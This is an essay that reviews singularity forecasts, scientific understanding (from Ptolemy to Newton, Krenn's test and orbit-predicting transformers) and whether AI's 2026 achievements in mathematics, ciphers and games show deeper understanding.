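| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | No stated test | Open |
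| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | About 2033 | A machine much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | A Turing test | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | No stated test | Open |

Good's forecast is the only one whose deadline has passed. His definition requires a machine to outperform people at every intellectual activity, and no machine came close in the twentieth century. He claimed only that success was more likely than failure, so one miss doesn't show that his reasoning was bad. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) repeated the argument with a looser date, "within a few decades", and more than five decades have passed since then.

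Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, but he also gave a range of dates, because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things within thirty years for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he meant a machine, he was right that it would not arrive before 2005. But he also counted people working closely with computers as a route to superhuman intelligence, and he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If such a team counted, superhuman intelligence existed before his range began. He evidently had something stronger in mind but did not say how anyone would recognize it.

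Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from hardware, comparing the processing power of computers with estimates for the human brain. Those estimates varied enormously. At a 1992 workshop described by Vinge, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected that they might be short by a factor of ten billion. Most participants expected computers to catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032.

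Vinge said that if no singularity was coming, he would expect hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips. Instead, the number of transistors on the best chips kept climbing for decades. In his 1998 replies he added a sign to look for in software. He would bet against a singularity if programmers went on specifying exactly what their systems should do, and on one if they turned to methods more like biology, with less predictable results. In the second case, he thought people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms in ten or fifteen years. Today's language models fit the second description well, since engineers train them and then have to study what they have made. Vinge was right about the direction of development, but that doesn't settle whether it leads to the minds he expected or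 whether those minds would be unpredictable.

Kurzweil based his 2029 date on a series of expected advances. He predicted that a supercomputer would match the brain's computing capacity by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy the same capacity by around 2020. Brain scans would then give scientists a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

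Scientists still don't have the brain model that Kurzweil expected to come from scans. The capable AI of 2026 came instead from training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil may well be right about 2029 anyway, but that would be weaker evidence for his date of 2045 than if each step had gone as planned.

The difficulty of the 2029 test depends on its rules, since a machine can fool a judge for five minutes much more easily than for two hours. Kurzweil's 2002 public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a panel of judges and two-hour interviews, so it should have a definite result. For 2045 he predicted "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", which no panel could judge without first agreeing on what counts as profound. He also predicted that $1,000 of hardware would have a billion times the power of all human brains. People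 will be able to check that price in 2045, but they won't be able to use it to determine whether human life has been transformed.

### Surveys and the estimates of 2026

AI researchers have been more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil, though they have become less so over time. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts and elsewhere asked several hundred of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. A similar survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023 moved that date to 2047. Nearly all of the change came in the last year between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT.

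The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50% date was 2116, sixty-nine years later than for every task, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Because the answers depend so much on the question's wording, they record researchers' opinions but are a poor guide to the date.

The heads of AI companies now give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, reportedly expected AGI within two to three years. Shane Legg, another co-founder, said in November that he provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg's version sets a lower bar. Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Both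 men know the technology well, but they work for a company that benefits if people believe their forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, went further in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible course of events, and its members' best guesses were generally later. Unusually, the scenario describes the steps leading to superintelligence, so readers can see month by month where it goes wrong.

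Some forecasters have greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records and specialists in AI how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the first group said about 2% and the specialists said about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

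Cotra thought she had made the same mistake within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. At the time, the best model managed about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. But the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours.

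In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. This is close to Cotra's January forecast, which had looked too slow in February, and far below her February correction. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR had added harder tasks by November.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons would stay meaningful. An hour spent debugging one simple problem is a single task, because each step depends on the one before, but a software project that takes months may be a bundle of shorter tasks that a team can divide. Once AI agents can reliably do those shorter tasks, the project's length may be a poor measure of its difficulty. Even a forecast that is clearly testable when it is made can therefore become hard to test as AI improves.

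One of her January forecasts comes closer to the idea of a singularity. She gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2026, without needing humans to come up with ideas or carry them out. In November people still led most of the research at Anthropic, so this is very unlikely to happen in time. That would be consistent with her forecast, since events given a 10% chance usually don't happen. If it did happen, it would meet a condition that most accounts set for an intelligence explosion. People would still disagree about whether a singularity had begun, because neither Vinge nor Kurzweil said how much faster progress would have to become or how badly forecasts would have to fail.

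## What it takes to understand something

Even an AI that did all AI research by itself would not necessarily understand the universe better than people do, because good results, even new ones, can come without understanding. For example, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for about fifteen centuries before anyone could show why they move as they do.

### Three ways to predict the planets

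Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, had each planet travel round a small circle whose centre travels round a larger circle near the Earth. His tables let a reader work out a planet's position on any date by looking up numbers and adding them. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses around the Sun, which made predictions much more accurate. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravity:

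F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

| Question | Ptolemy | Kepler | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Mars be next March? | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Why does Mars sometimes seem to move backwards? | No reason given | Earth overtakes it | Earth overtakes it |
| Why are the orbits ellipses? | – | No reason given | It follows from the law |
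| How long would our year be if the Sun were four times as heavy? | No answer | No answer | Half as long |
| Why does gravity weaken with the square of distance? | – | – | No reason given |

Ptolemy's small circle reproduces the apparent backward motion of Mars only because he set the circle's speed to fit the observations. In Kepler's system, Earth passes Mars on the inside, so Mars appears to move backward, like a slower car being overtaken. Kepler's laws contain no masses, so they can't predict how a heavier Sun would change the length of a year. Newton's laws can. They give a year of 2π√(r³/GM) for a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, so a star four times as massive would halve the year at the same radius. Newton's explanation is also limited, because he could not say why gravity follows an inverse square.

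A clockwork model of the solar system performs well if its brass planets end up in the right places. Someone who uses it, or Ptolemy's tables, to find out where Mars will be next March is making a prediction. If the prediction is right and the person has good reason to trust it, the person also knows where Mars will be. An explanation gives the reason Mars will be there. A student can memorize an explanation without understanding it, and recite Newton's law correctly with no idea how a heavier Sun would change the length of the year.

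### Seeing consequences without calculating

Some philosophers doubted that understanding belongs in an account of science. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern study of scientific explanation, thought it was subjective, a psychological by-product of doing science. Some physicists tied understanding to a particular aid. Lord Kelvin wanted a mechanical model of whatever he studied, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualize it.

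The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat models and pictures as tools for understanding, and define understanding by what the tools let scientists do. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues adopt their definition in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). By this definition, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences in outline without performing exact calculations.

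Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. Someone who understands Newton's law of gravity can see that the pull on Earth would halve while Earth kept its speed, so Earth would swing outwards. They would need a calculation to find that a planet on a circular orbit would have exactly the speed needed to escape.

The condition about exact calculation makes sense even for computers, which don't need shortcuts to make up for slow calculation as people do. A computer could simulate the lighter Sun in a fraction of a second, but each simulation gives the answer for only one star and one planet. A person who reasons that a weaker pull means a wider orbit has a rough answer for every planet and star, and also knows which details can be ignored.

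Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Christiaan Huygens, a leading physicist of Newton's time, thought it absurd that bodies could attract each other across empty space. Physics students now use the idea without discomfort.

A false theory can also be intelligible. An astronomer trained in Ptolemy's model could picture its circles and see roughly what a planet would do next. But the model brings the Moon almost twice as close to Earth at some times as at others, so the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide, and it never does. Newton's law isn't exactly true either, since it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but it works for comets and moons that Newton never knew about. A good test of understanding therefore has to include cases the theory wasn't built to fit.

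### How AI could contribute to understanding

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They think scientists would still be dissatisfied without understanding how it made its predictions. In 2022 they described AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an oracle of this kind.

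Krenn and colleagues see three roles for AI. It can work as a microscope by simulating things that no instrument can observe. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions for the sugar molecules attached to it. AI can also be a source of inspiration. A computer search for new quantum experiments found one with much more entanglement than the researchers expected, and they worked out why, which gave them a principle they could use without a computer. In both roles, people do the understanding. In the third role, the AI itself would understand, but Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in the literature or among the dozens of scientists they surveyed.

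"On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence" (Krenn et al., 2022) proposes two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has scientific understanding. The machine could recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or it could transfer its understanding to a human expert. In the paper's proposed test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the two separately in various contexts. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher passes.

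A textbook would fail the test because it can't answer the referee's questions, even if the student learned everything from it. A current chatbot would probably pass the test on Newton's law, which thousands of books explain. This is one reason Krenn and colleagues ask for new understanding. When a program rediscovers a known law, its makers knew what they were looking for and may have steered the program toward it through their choice of data, perhaps without noticing.

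The test is less suitable for comparing AI with people, because it can detect only what a human student is able to learn. Krenn and colleagues don't consider this a restriction, because they think a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it, however far it goes beyond what experts know. If they are wrong, a machine could understand more than any human and still fail the test because no human student could learn what it was teaching.

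### A model that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a small version of the oracle. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the next position from earlier ones. On solar systems it was not trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

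To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, showing it the true force at only 1% of the points in orbits from our solar system. A model that already worked with masses and distances should have needed few examples, because a short formula gives the force from those quantities, but this model predicted the force poorly.

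Vafa and colleagues then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and did not depend on distance. The same procedure gave Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

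The comparison model had an advantage. A heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same speed follow practically the same orbit, so a model given only positions can hardly infer a planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Some error was therefore unavoidable, but the unknown mass doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance or change from one sample to the next.

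Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned little about the position beyond what its original task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the planets to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The model began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and learned this only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable distances, the model could not learn a force that depends on distance.

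Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their model then predicted planets in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the past orbit and continuing the curve. To get a Newtonian model, they also had to restrict it to the most recent positions. Newton's laws show why this works. Over a short time step Δt,

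next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that predicts an orbiting body's next position from only the last two also needs the acceleration, which depends on gravity, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force. If it sees the whole orbit, it can continue the ellipse without working out the force.

An ordinary transformer can learn Newtonian mechanics under the right conditions. Training it to predict accurately was not enough to make it do so, because Kepler's method also predicts well. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, but when they chose to shorten the model's memory, they already knew that Newton's laws need only the present position and velocity. Krenn and colleagues warned about this advantage of hindsight.

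These models learned from orbits alone, whereas a modern language model's training data includes many books that discuss gravity. The two studies show that accurate predictions would be poor evidence that such a model has learned Newton's law, though they don't show that it hasn't.

### Whether better prediction means more intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed measuring AI progress by prediction. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. In his view, the other techniques mostly make use of this intelligence.

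Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can assign the shortest codes to whatever is most likely to come next. Newton's laws compress Ptolemy's tables in a similar sense. Someone who knows the laws, the masses, and the positions and velocities on one day can recalculate the tables instead of keeping them. This is a good reason to expect prediction to lead to understanding, since a model under enough pressure to compress its data should eventually find the law behind them. But the orbit study suggests that a model can predict extremely well long before it finds that law.

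A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

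OpenAI has tested how well its models predict text from its own code, with lower scores being better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the score has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Because the test material is OpenAI's code, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would predict, say, the results of physics experiments.

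Pachocki wanted AI companies to set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become and requiring safeguards before each step, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

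Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at that task. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that humans did worse than even a small model from the GPT-3 family. By this measure, AI overtook people when it could still barely do arithmetic. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but it doesn't show what score would match human ability in science or any other field.

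Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to using loss alone as a limit, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his three reasons.

He mainly objects that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was hardly better at prediction,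 so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from training after pretraining.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to something that does occur. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI depart from what people intend.

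The two scientists disagree less than this suggests. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal. Pachocki may be right that prediction supplies the intelligence and that later training draws it out. But Kaplan's figures show that models which predict equally well can differ greatly in what they do, so perplexity can't serve as a measure of intelligence in use. It also doesn't indicate which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

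Anthropic's index is limited as a guide to understanding in a different way, because it summarizes test performance. A model could improve on both measures and still just continue the curve, as Kepler's method does, when solving the problem requires Newton's law. Changing the problem, as Vafa and colleagues did, is a better way to test whether a model understands it.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle would have rejected all of these tests. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules, matching shapes with shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He could be answering questions about the planets without knowing it. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by following rules, so Searle concluded that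 running a program can never be enough for understanding.

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the system, like a single component in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then be running a second mind, and that we can't tell from his ignorance of Chinese what that mind understands.

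Others proposed giving the machine cameras and limbs, so that its word for "Mars" would be connected to the red dot in the sky. Searle thought this would only bring more symbols into the room. Some imagined a program that copies every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle compared it to someone opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like the brain, which he thought wouldn't understand Chinese either. But this objection is harder for him to answer, because no single nerve cell in a real brain understands Chinese, and yet the speaker does.

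The rulebook in Searle's argument could not be a list of prepared answers for a real conversation. If there were ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A rulebook small enough to exist would have to work the answers out, and to answer new questions about the planets it would probably need to contain something like a theory of how they move. Part of the argument's appeal comes from picturing the rulebook as a list, which few people would say understands anything. It is much less obvious that a system that works out its answers understands nothing, though Searle would still have said so.

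Searle's Chinese room objection does not affect forecasts of what AI will do, because he assumes the room answers perfectly. He questions whether the symbols mean anything to the system that uses them, an issue he later tied to consciousness.

A test of abilities can't settle whether a machine is conscious. Some philosophers think any system organized in the right way has experiences, whatever it is made of. Others agree with Searle that experience requires a brain or something with the same causal powers. Both groups could expect a machine to give the same answer about a heavier Sun. Asking the machine about its experiences doesn't help much either, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of experience.

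Consciousness can also exist without this kind of understanding, as it presumably does in a dog watching the Moon. Even in people, feeling that they understand something is an unreliable sign that they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work.

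### A working test

A practical test can leave consciousness open and look for four abilities:

- **Explain.** The system can give reasons from which the fact follows, and answer further questions about them, such as why an orbit is an ellipse and not a circle.
- **Foresee.** It can tell roughly what would happen if conditions changed, without a full calculation, as with the Sun that loses half its mass.
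- **Apply to new cases.** It can use the idea far from where it came from. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to work out from irregularities in the motion of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of that place.
- **Ask fruitful questions.** It can see what is worth finding out next. Newton asked whether the force that pulls an apple to the ground also reaches the Moon.

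A system, like a person, can do well in one subject and badly in another. Some systems will have only some of the four abilities. For example, the model that fitted ellipses could predict the next stretch of an orbit but had no basis for predicting how the orbit would differ if the Sun were heavier.

Unlike the test Krenn and colleagues proposed, this one doesn't require a human to follow the explanation. If an AI's theory were too hard for people, they could still check whether the consequences the AI predicted took place, and whether the theory worked in cases outside the AI's training data.

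Fruitful questions are the hardest to judge, because there are no known answers to check them against and their value can take a very long time to become clear. Huygens and others asked how gravity could act across empty space. Physicists learned how good a question that was only with Einstein's general relativity, more than two centuries later.

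## Whether beating humans in many fields shows deeper understanding

By December 2026, AI had proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades and deciphered letters that nobody had fully read for two centuries. It is tempting to infer that AI will come to understand the universe better than people do. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. AI beats the best humans in many fields.
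2. One general ability explains those wins.
3. That ability is what understanding the universe requires.
4. So AI will understand the universe better than humans do.

The reported successes directly support only the claim that AI beats humans in many fields. Someone can accept all of them and still reject the conclusion that AI understands more deeply, because the wins might have several unrelated causes, or a common cause that has little to do with understanding.

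### Chess engines and AlphaFold

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Kasparov. Its programmers, with help from grandmasters, had written a formula for scoring positions, and the machine, which could only play chess, chose the move that led to the best scores. Later engines learned by playing against themselves and became so strong that grandmasters now study ideas from them, but these engines also contain no knowledge of anything outside chess.

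AlphaFold is used in a more important field, the study of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures to predict the shape from the chain, often about as accurately as an experiment. It also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein.

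AlphaFold works for many proteins outside its training data, so it has learned something general about proteins. But it predicts a protein's final shape, not how the chain folds into it, and AlphaFold 2, the version that made it famous, couldn't reliably predict how a single mutation would change that shape.

Specialized programs can beat humans in many fields without showing deeper understanding. Deep Blue won at chess through speed, and AlphaFold succeeded through a great deal of data about one kind of molecule, proteins. Even a hundred such programs, each the best in its own field, would not amount to a general ability.

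The case for deeper understanding is stronger when a model wasn't built for the problem it solved. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* contrasts AlphaFold's protein structures with a discovery in which a general-purpose language model overturned an idea of the mathematician Paul Erdős. People had tried to solve that problem and failed. By autumn 2026, there were many more such successes, in fields with little in common.

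### Two proofs

When a circular ripple on a pond travels inwards, the water at the centre leaps up for an instant and then falls back. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves in general behave somewhat like this. They can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so they are much less focused at a typical moment than at the most extreme one. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, followed a day later.

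People had already contributed a good deal. Sogge had asked the question, and mathematicians had shown that a positive answer would settle other famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture. That conjecture is about shapes that contain a needle pointing in each direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture says its dimension must equal that of the space around it. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Less than two years later, as 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) points out, Wang and Zahl's result had become a special case of the AI's.

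The model constructed an auxiliary equation that was the key to the new proof. OpenAI consulted outside experts only after it had the proof, to discuss how to share it. Finding an equation that makes a hard problem manageable looks much more like understanding than anything Deep Blue did.

People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer but follow no obvious pattern. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number. Up to one million, it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error there is below about 550, and that it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

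Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he steered the work from an easier setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Progress was quick, as Anthropic had reported only a partial result about the hypothesis in August, according to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026).

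The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checkers. Experts also have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

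Beating humans in many fields is better evidence of ability than of understanding. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of Claude's proof of a mathematical hypothesis, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero concluded that people now knew the hypothesis was true without knowing how or why. Claude may have understood why, but it had not yet given an explanation that showed this.

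### A coded letter and an unfamiliar game

In 1809 Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, received a coded message about the positions of French and allied troops. Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry reproduction of the message from a 1969 French Army journal. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, two jobs that usually need different specialists.

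Church chose the letter, spent some evenings on it and had the result checked by Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. But Church told The Straits Times (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026) that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, so the expertise in this solution came mainly from the model.

The problem was easier than the 217 years suggest. Church said that historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important problems to solve, and the task might have taken a person weeks without digital tools. More impressively, people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list since mid-September, though he expects some to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant material.

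In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to measure general ability more directly. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

In that run, Astra used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so nearly 30 points depended on software that people had built around the model. Even 70.3% is a large improvement in eight months, and it is hard to explain by memory alone if the games were new to the model. It is uncertain how new they were, because companies can train models on similar games once a test's format is public. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on AI benchmarks, considers them fundamentally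 broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

People could already solve every game, so a perfect score would show only that AI had caught up with them at this kind of learning.

### One ability, many abilities or persistence

The same family of models deciphered old letters and learned new games, and similar general-purpose models proved theorems. A shared ability is therefore a more plausible explanation for these results than it was for those of Deep Blue and AlphaFold. But one model can contain many skills it learned separately. Similarly, a large university can beat any single person at most subjects, although its physicists and linguists may have no special ability in common.

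Chalmers warned that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise argues that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do and needs better tests of its own. A useful experiment would be to train a model further in mathematics alone and see whether it also improved at reading old ciphers. If it did, the two skills would probably have something in common.

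Even if AI's successes in different fields have a common cause, that cause might not be understanding. Church thought AI mostly brings "persistence" to codebreaking. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, similarly said AI could be most useful in research by exploring a thousand dead ends to find the occasional connection that humans had missed.

Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem each time it tries. After 3,000 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one has succeeded. A mathematician might have a one in ten chance per attempt but need a year for each. The mathematician probably understands the problem much better, but the model will usually solve it first because it can make attempts so much faster.

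Persistence can't be the whole explanation. Blind guessing would never find a proof of local smoothing, because there are too many possible proofs. A model has to know a great deal to have even one chance in a thousand. Hulick also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who credits the models' vast knowledge of mathematics and their skill at combining existing things. Much human discovery works like this too. Newton combined Kepler's ellipses with Galileo's findings on falling bodies, and we still credit him with deep understanding.

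But 3,000 attempts are useful only if someone or something can recognize the one that worked.

### Successes that are easy to check

In all four of these cases, there is a quick way to recognize success.

| Success | Who set the problem | How to recognize a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Sogge, in 1991 | A computer checks the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | A computer checks the proof |
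| Letter to Marmont | Whoever encoded it | The right key gives a sensible message |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The test's designers | The player wins the game |

This is partly because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Whether results can be checked also affects how people use AI after training. *math discovery at scale* describes how the AlphaEvolve agent searches for whatever scores highest on a function that people give it, so someone first has to find a way to score solutions numerically. For many questions in history or philosophy, nobody knows how to do that. The successes of 2026 are therefore a poor sample of intellectual work, and they may make AI look more capable than it is at tasks that nobody can check quickly.

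News reports add another kind of selection, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same model tried. The First Proof test avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in the second round, in June 2026, the best model solved six of ten research problems that it had not seen before. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the figure at six or seven. AI is improving quickly, so the best models would probably do better now, six months later. The test also records the failures, which are as informative as the successes and which a press release would have left out.

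First Proof also bans mathematical help from people. In its first round, human experts had given OpenAI's models feedback on the solutions OpenAI submitted. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians behind the test, asked in Scientific American how anyone can separate the human contribution to a solution from the AI's once people take part. Her question also applies to the Riemann proof. Alpöge took part in it, so it is a case of an expert with AI, rather than AI alone, beating all the experts who had worked without AI.

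A good reply to the worry about selection is that METR's November update found models also improving at tasks that are hard to score, though still weak at some kinds of judgement, such as designing useful tests of AI. Bauschard lists two cases in which people used GPT-6 models for such work. For a historian, one model took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. A Stanford physicist spent months with another on a proposal for combining gravity with quantum mechanics. Nothing like a proof-checker exists for either result, so specialists will have to judge them, perhaps for years. Evidence of success in these fields will therefore be weaker and arrive later than in fields where results can be checked automatically, even if AI is equally good at both.

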